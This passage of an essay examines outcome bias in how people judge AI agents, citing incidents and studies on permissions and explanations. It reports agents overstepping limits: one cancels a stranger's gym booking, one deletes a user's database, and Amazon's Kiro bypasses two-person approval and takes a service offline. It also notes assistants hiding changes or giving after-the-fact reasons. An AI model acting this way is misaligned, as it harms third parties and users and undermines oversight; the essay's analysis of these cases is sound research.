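Tidying a desktop plausibly includes moving files and deleting obvious rubbish, so the agent had some authority to act. Whether its decision was reasonable depends on what it checked first. If it confirmed that the photos were backed up elsewhere, and the backup later proved faulty, the user was unlucky. If it deleted the folder without looking inside, the decision was reckless, since moving the folder somewhere safe would have taken almost no effort. It isn't clear from the published summary what the agent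 checked, but how easy the safer option was counts against it.

Clear cases of an agent taking reasonable initiative and failing may be rare partly because careful agents avoid the disasters that attract attention. When an agent carefully rebooks a flight and the traveler ends up at an airport overnight as a result, it rarely makes the news.

#### The gym waiting list

The last case comes closest to an unauthorized action that worked. An agent running on OpenClaw, the open-source program that the Virginia Tech students used, was exploring a gym's booking system for its user, who was fourth on a waiting list. It found that anyone could cancel other people's reservations. In its report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent said it had tested this on the person in first place and told the user, "you've moved from #4 to #3 already".

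The user gained a place when the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, but the agent had no right to do this, and nothing suggests that it needed to try the cancellation on a real person. Wang and colleagues report that when asked to undo it, the agent said it could not. Nobody seems to have praised the agent, and the incident was reported because someone else lost out. If the agent had moved its user up without hurting anyone, there would probably have been no incident to report.

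An interview in *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who run AI companions as agents, suggests how easily unrequested actions can pass without comment. One woman said she rarely interfered with what her agent did, but when it revealed her occupation in a forum post, she asked it to delete and revise the post. Her objection was reasonable, because a post that reveals personal information is worse conduct, as well as a worse result, than one that doesn't. But the agent may have taken similar risks in earlier posts that she had no reason to check.

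### What users do with an agent's permissions

If people judge agents by results, we would expect them to give agents more freedom after good results and less after bad ones. Lemkin's first week with Replit fits that pattern. He was so pleased with it that he expected to spend about $8,000 a month on it, before its agent deleted his database.

Larger datasets give only partial evidence. Anthropic has analysed logs from its coding agent, Claude Code, which normally asks before taking certain actions but lets users approve everything automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share grows with experience. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions,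 according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text. They seem to move from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong.

These figures compare users by experience, not by how the agent's last action turned out. A growing share of automatic approvals could mean that good results make people more trusting, or that cautious users leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and nobody changes their habits. If 15 of those 20 and 30 of the other 80 are still using the agent a year later, the share who approve everything automatically has risen from 20% to 33%.

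Logs of whole sessions, unlike complaints, include the agent's successes. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected real users' sessions with coding agents and had a language model rate each one's success. It gave 87.5% of them a score of 50 or more, while the 50 worst scored between 2 and 15. Users therefore mostly learn from experience that the agent usually does what they ask. But these scores measure whether the agent fulfilled the request, so they don't show how users reacted to actions they hadn't requested.

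Knowing about bad results does not seem to make people check an agent's actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people who let agents do more may also come across more incidents.

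Mittal and colleagues found a similar pattern for personal experience in their survey. Participants who had lived through a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than those who had only thought it plausible. They were also more willing to keep delegating, by 0.87 points on a five-point scale. The researchers compare this to a known finding that people making risky choices give a risk more weight when they read about it than when they experience it. Another explanation is that the survey recruited people who still used agents often, so it missed anyone who had given up on them after a disaster.

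When an agent had overstepped, participants tended to suggest changing its permissions. Across all failures, though, people who had only imagined the problem were more likely to suggest this than people who had experienced it. Those who had experienced it more often changed their instructions or checked the agent's work. One person whose agent had overstepped discarded its changes and redid the fix by hand. This person now reviews every change before accepting it, but rated the failure as only slightly serious and expected to delegate again. This is a sensible response, because it addresses the overstepping while letting the person keep using the agent.

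Organizations also change permissions after bad results. After the deletion, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from development ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent only plans. Wang and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's access, which let it bypass the usual approval by two people, and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. This took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon had had at least one similar disruption a few months earlier but tightened its review rules only after this one. The flaw existed before the outage, but the company may have learned of it only because of the outage.

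Some evidence suggests that users look beyond results when deciding how much freedom to give an agent. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, reliability was not enough. More than half of the answers called for agents with limits on what they can do, whose actions people can see or undo. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also considered whether they could reverse an action and whether it fitted the task, both of which a person can judge before knowing the result.

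The same study raises a problem with inferring users' judgments from their approvals. People may approve a request because they are tired of being asked rather than because they trust the agent. A system that uses past approvals to decide what an agent may do in future could treat approvals given out of fatigue as signs of trust. If users had become more permissive after a run of lucky results, the system would learn that too.

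## Whether explaining the reasoning reduces the effect

To reduce outcome bias, developers can explain an assistant's decision by telling the user the odds or giving her the assistant's reasons. They can also ask her to ignore the result, or ask for her opinion at a different time or in a different form. Stating the odds and asking people to ignore the result both leave much of the bias in place. Reasons can help people use a machine well, but there is little evidence that they make anyone less sensitive to luck. Asking for a judgment before the result is known looks more promising, although it makes the user depend more on what the assistant tells her.

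### Stating the odds, or asking people to ignore the result

Telling the traveller the odds and what the assistant checked removes one good reason to judge its decision by the result, because a bad trip no longer suggests carelessness. If she still thinks less of the assistant after a bad trip, that is outcome bias.

The experiments suggest that much of the bias remains when the reasoning is explained. Aiyer and colleagues found a large bias even though people could rate the bypass decision only after correctly stating the risk of death. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, found it too when some participants judged how much effort others had made. The judges could see the effort exactly, but luck still affected their judgments. Brownback and Kuhn point out that this can give people less reason to try.

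A vivid event may also outweigh stated odds. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, mention research in which people gave less weight to risk figures when they also had anecdotes. A night spent on an airport bench would probably influence a user more than an anecdote supplied by a researcher.

Asking people to set the result aside doesn't seem to remove outcome bias either. Baron and Hershey's students were reminded to judge the decision itself, but they still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. So did the online participants who told Aiyer and colleagues that results should not count. Because all the students got the reminder, we can't tell whether it reduced the bias.

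People may be unable to disregard an outcome when asked to, even if they want to. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story ended, then asked what odds they would have given that ending if they hadn't known it, or what odds other people who didn't know it would give. Their answers were higher than the odds given by people who didn't know the ending. This is hindsight bias rather than outcome bias, but in both cases people have to imagine not knowing something they know.

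### What explanations did in the robot experiments

Gurney and colleagues reanalyzed two building-search experiments that were designed to test explanations, so some versions of the robot gave reasons for their advice.

In the experiment with 24 buildings, some of the robots were always right, and others had a faulty camera that missed armed gunmen. One kind of explanation gave the robot's confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment". Another listed what its sensors had or hadn't picked up. Wang, Pynadath and Hill describe a version of this experiment with 160 people and six robots, and explain how these explanations could help. When the faulty camera missed a gunman, another sensor might still detect danger, and the conflict would lower the robot's stated confidence. This warned participants some of the times when the robot was wrong. The list of sensor readings could also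 help them work out which sensor to distrust.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill report that the explanations improved trust, people's understanding of the robot and the team's performance. Gurney and colleagues add that when the robot was faulty, better explanations were associated with better decisions by participants.

The experiment with 45 buildings compared a robot that gave no reasons, one that gave the reasons for its assessment, and one that also told participants what it had learned from its mistakes. After an error, for example, the third robot said it had updated its model. Participants who worked with this robot followed its advice more often than the other groups did and made more correct choices. Most of the extra compliance came when the robot told them they did not need protective gear, which could get them killed in the simulation if the advice was wrong.

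Even so, people's ratings of the robot still followed their own results after Gurney and colleagues had allowed for differences between its versions. But their model can't show whether an explanation makes this effect smaller, because it assumes that results matter equally for every version. Testing that would take one more term:

rating = baseline + *a* × share of correct choices + *c* × share of correct choices (counted only if the robot explained itself) + the other factors

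Here *a* is the effect of results when there is no explanation, and *a* + *c* is the effect when there is one. If *a* were 4.5 and *c* were −2, explanations would cut the effect nearly in half. Leaving the term out means assuming that *c* is zero.

Explanations could also raise a robot's ratings without making anyone judge it more fairly. A participant who makes better choices because of an explanation gets better results, and may then rate the robot higher because of them. A company that added explanations to its assistant might see its ratings improve and wrongly conclude that users had stopped letting luck affect their judgments.

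### Agents that explain what they have done

The robots in these experiments explained advice, which participants could refuse. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations of actions that a machine had chosen itself. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that keeps explicit records of its beliefs and goals. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group read only what the machine did, and another also read a full explanation. A third group read a contrastive explanation, which covers only why the machine did one thing instead of a particular alternative.

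Winikoff illustrates the difference with an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. Someone who asks why it took its own card instead of borrowing one needs only two of them, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own.

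Among the 104 people whose answers Winikoff analyzed, those who read contrastive explanations trusted the machines more (medians of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5) than those who read full ones (3.0 to 3.2). People who read no explanation fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less inclined than those who read none to believe the machine had done what it should. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

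The machines were doing their assigned jobs, and Winikoff didn't vary the outcomes. So the study shows that an explanation can lower people's opinion of a reasonable action, but not what happens when the action fails.

An experiment on teamwork comes closer to the case of an assistant that oversteps. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) asked 156 people about an AI or human teammate that explained its own behaviour. Explanations increased trust when the AI had disobeyed an order but reduced it when the AI had lied. A good reason can justify disobedience, but explaining a lie may mostly confirm that the AI lied. An assistant that rebooked a flight and hid the change might therefore gain nothing by explaining itself later.

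Telling the user afterwards doesn't always help, even when there is nothing to hide. In Oh and colleagues' study, participants lost trust in the agent that added a review session to the calendar without asking, although it reported what it had done. The warehouse robot that refused to block an emergency exit did better, but it explained its refusal at the time, before anyone could be harmed.

### How an explanation can backfire

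Suppose the assistant's explanation includes the 10% chance that the new flight will go wrong, and the airline then cancels the flight. The traveller can find the best argument against the rebooking in that explanation, and it may seem stronger to her than it did before, as in Baron and Hershey's surgery cases. Baron and Hershey also note that a judge can always argue that the decision-maker should have gathered more information or considered other options. This is just as true after a success, but people are more likely to notice it after a failure. A traveller stuck at the airport will probably notice that the assistant could have asked her.

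The explanation also proves that the assistant knew about the risk. In Stuart and Kneer's fertilizer story, blame depended far more on knowledge of the pollution than on whether anyone fell ill. A developer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to leave the risk out of the explanation, although the traveller needs to know about it to judge the decision properly.

#### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

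A well-written explanation can also make a bad decision look sound. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, together with an AI model's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not check them. Participants earned $0.25 each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. Each of five groups of about 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

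| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 41% |

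People who saw an argument that the answer was right were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Only seeing arguments on both sides clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the summary did so slightly. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a gap like that between 54% and 47% would arise by chance about three times in ten. Palod and colleagues also conclude that the model's written reasoning persuades people regardless of whether the answer is correct. Their figures support this less well, because people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones.

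People who can't check an answer may be the easiest to persuade. When participants said they didn't know how to solve a problem, 54% of the answers they accepted after reading a one-sided argument were wrong, the same share as with no explanation. The share was 46% with arguments on both sides and 44% with the model's reasoning. A traveller who knows nothing about fare rules is in a similar position when she reads a note from the careless assistant. "Your connection was at risk, so I secured one of the last seats on the later flight" sounds responsible and could be entirely true, but it leaves out that the assistant never checked whether changing the ticket would make it worthless.

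#### Reasons written afterwards

An explanation written after a decision may have little to do with how the assistant reached it. In Palod and colleagues' study, one model answered the questions and another wrote the one-sided arguments, so they could not describe how the first model reasoned. Participants still found 83% of the arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own written reasoning. That reasoning may not be reliable either, since research cited by Palod and colleagues shows that models don't always follow the steps they write down.

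If the assistant writes its explanation after it knows the result, it can choose reasons that fit. For example, a careless assistant might change a traveller's ticket without checking whether it was flexible, learn that it was when the change goes through, and then give that as its reason. The lucky result would then affect the traveller's judgment through the explanation, even if she tried to ignore the result itself.

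The outcome can also affect how people judge an explanation. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, people watched a video of an AI agent succeeding or failing before they received an explanation of how it makes decisions. Seeing the agent crash affected their opinion of the explanation. They also found explanations in ordinary language easier to use, but predicted the agent's behaviour better from a diagram of its decision rules.

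Reading an assistant's reasons can also make a user overlook what she knows herself. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants predicted which job candidates an employer would hire, first alone and then with an AI model's recommendation. The researchers told them that they had one piece of information about each candidate that the model lacked. Some saw none of the model's reasoning, some saw a little and some saw a lot. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust but led them to make less use of what only they knew. A traveller who reads a convincing case for the later flight might overlook that she could stay with her sister in the city where she changes planes.

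### Comparing cases side by side

In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that comparing two decisions made people rely more on the results, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In five experiments, some participants evaluated either a person whose fair intentions led to a bad outcome or one whose selfish intentions led to a good outcome, and others evaluated both together. These two people are much like a careful assistant with bad luck and a careless one with good luck.

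People who evaluated both gave more weight to outcomes, including when they decided on rewards and punishments and when they judged how valuable it would be to deal with the person again. In another experiment, participants who recommended how to divide funds between investment managers were also more biased when they evaluated the managers together.

The likely reason is that outcomes are easy to compare. Arriving that evening is plainly better than spending the night at the airport, but comparing what two assistants checked before they acted takes more thought. Sezer and colleagues tested something similar in their last experiment by drawing attention to intentions before participants learned the outcomes. This helped participants who evaluated both individuals overcome the bias. The finding doesn't show that the same prompt would help someone judging a single case, as the traveller does.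 Intentions also differ from care, since an assistant can mean well and still fail to check the fare rules.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has since been accused of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. Her three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators record who collected the data for their joint papers, that she was not involved in collecting the data for any of the five experiments.

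Comparing two outcomes of the same decision is more promising than comparing two decision-makers, because the outcomes differ only by luck. But many of Baron and Hershey's students who rated both outcomes equally were only repeating their earlier answer. In Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment, participants still paid much more for good results when they set both payments side by side.

AI developers often show a rater two responses and ask which is better. If the responses are records of two agents at work and show how each task ended, Sezer and colleagues' findings suggest that the rater may favor the agent with the better result too much. Developers could cut off each record before the result, as AURA-Eval does when it tests agents' decisions.

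### Judging before the result is known

In Ismagilova and Ploner's investment experiment, setting rewards before the result, when it could not yet sway the judge, removed a 21-point gap between lucky and unlucky agents. Average pay stayed roughly the same. Because the investment succeeded only one time in three, agents judged afterwards would average about 18.4 points, against 20.6 for those judged in advance, a difference within the margins of error.

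People won't necessarily choose to avoid information that biases their judgment. Brownback and Kuhn let principals choose whether to see information about luck, and the principals did not avoid it, although it biased them. Having an independent third party judge instead didn't prevent the bias either. So it probably isn't enough to let users hide the results or to send complaints to a neutral reviewer who knows the outcome. The company would have to ask for the rating before the result exists.

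The traveller, for example, could rate the rebooking when the assistant tells her about it, several hours before the later flight leaves. Suppose she gives it 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, then −1 that night at the airport. If she has learned nothing more about what the assistant knew, the three-point drop measures the effect of the result on her judgment. Recording an early rating might also make her slower to change her mind.

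Before the flight leaves, she has little to go on except the assistant's own account. If that account is false, she might have learned this from the result. Early ratings therefore keep bad luck from lowering a careful assistant's rating, but they also favour an assistant that is good at sounding careful.

A company with many users can get around this by using early ratings to learn what users think of each decision, and pooled results to check whether the assistant's stated odds are right. Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 notes that each give a 10% chance of trouble. If the odds are right and the trips are independent, the share that go wrong should be within about 0.6 percentage points of 10% in 95% of cases. If 18% go wrong, the assistant is overconfident, however good its notes sound. A traveller with four disrupted trips a year has too few to run this check, but the company could publish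 its results for her.

### A note written before the assistant acts

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents should explain themselves both before and after they act, so that the user can learn the system's limits and contest or reverse what it does. An agent could explain itself while planning, once it has a plan, after each step or at the end. The article compares advance explanations to work on robots that show people their plans so that people can propose alternatives.

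Here is what the careful assistant might send at 2:00 p.m., before it changes anything:

> Your first flight is running three hours late, so you will probably miss your connection. I plan to move you to the 8:10 p.m. flight, which has three seats left, and tell the hotel you will be late. I checked the fare rules, and changes are free today. There is a 90% chance that this saves you about 30 minutes, and a 10% chance that something goes wrong with the new flight and you lose about an hour. The seats may sell out if I wait for your approval, so I will make the change at 2:10 unless you tell me not to. You can reply "undo" by 4:00, and I will move you back to your original connection if it still has a seat.

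The odds are in percentages because of a study that Wang, Pynadath and Hill cite, in which people made better medical choices when they read "67%" than when they read "2 out of 3".

The third paragraph of the note considers the obvious alternative of asking and waiting. The value of asking depends on how likely she is to reply in time. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she sees the message before the seats sell out, and a 90% chance that the change suits her. A change that suits her is worth 21 minutes on average, as before. One that doesn't, perhaps because she would rather stay with her sister, is as bad for her as losing 60 minutes.

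| What the assistant does | Average value to the traveller |
|---|---|
| Rebooks at once without telling her | 0.9 × 21 − 0.1 × 60 = 12.9 minutes |
| Asks, and rebooks only if she says yes | 0.8 × 0.9 × 21 = 15.1 minutes |
| Sends the note, and rebooks unless she objects in time | 0.9 × 21 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 = 17.7 minutes |

Sending the note is the best option here because it gets her the seat when she doesn't reply and usually prevents the change when she has a reason to refuse it. But if an unwanted change lost her 300 minutes, asking would still be worth 15.1 minutes and the note only 12.9. These figures also leave out how much she minds the assistant acting without her approval, and Oh and colleagues found that many people mind this a lot. If she has told it always to ask, it should ask.

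Being able to undo the change protects her from the assistant misjudging what she wants but not from bad luck, because her original connection has left by the time the airline cancels the 8:10.

Most parts of the note have some evidence behind them, but it is rarely evidence that they reduce outcome bias.

| Part of the note | What supports it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant checked | In the experiments that Gurney and colleagues reanalyzed, better explanations went with better decisions | Whether explanations weaken the effect of results on ratings |
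| The odds | They remove a sensible reason to suspect carelessness after a bad result | Aiyer and colleagues found a large bias among people who knew the odds |
| The risk of losing an hour | People accepted the fewest wrong answers when Palod and colleagues gave them arguments on both sides | The improvement could be chance, and the risk may stand out after a failure |
| Why it won't wait for approval | Winikoff found more trust after contrastive explanations than after full ones | Trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation |
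| How to undo the change | The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted to be able to undo agents' actions | Whether it changes how people judge an action that turns out badly |
| Sending it before the result | Judging in advance removed the effect of luck on rewards in Ismagilova and Ploner's experiment | Whether reading the note early helps someone who judges only after the result |

The last row matters most in practice. Ismagilova and Ploner's principals committed to a reward in advance, but a traveller who reads the note at 2:00 and rates the assistant at midnight already knows the result and can weigh it only against her memory of the note. Sezer and colleagues found that considering intentions before learning the outcome helped people who were comparing two individuals, so the note might help her too. Asking her to rate the plan when she reads it would be safer.

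The flight experiment proposed earlier could test the note with a small change. Half the participants would first read the note, while the others would read only that the assistant had moved the flight. Participants would then read either that the rebooking worked or that it failed. Detecting whether the note halves an effect of 0.6 standard deviations would again take about 1,400 people. Everyone would need to know the odds and that the assistant had checked the fare rules. Otherwise, the note might narrow the gap by giving people information that should affect their judgment.

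Another group should read an equally polished note from the careless assistant that gives the delay and the number of seats left but doesn't mention the fare rules. If people rate that decision as highly as the careful one, the note is raising the careless assistant's ratings too.
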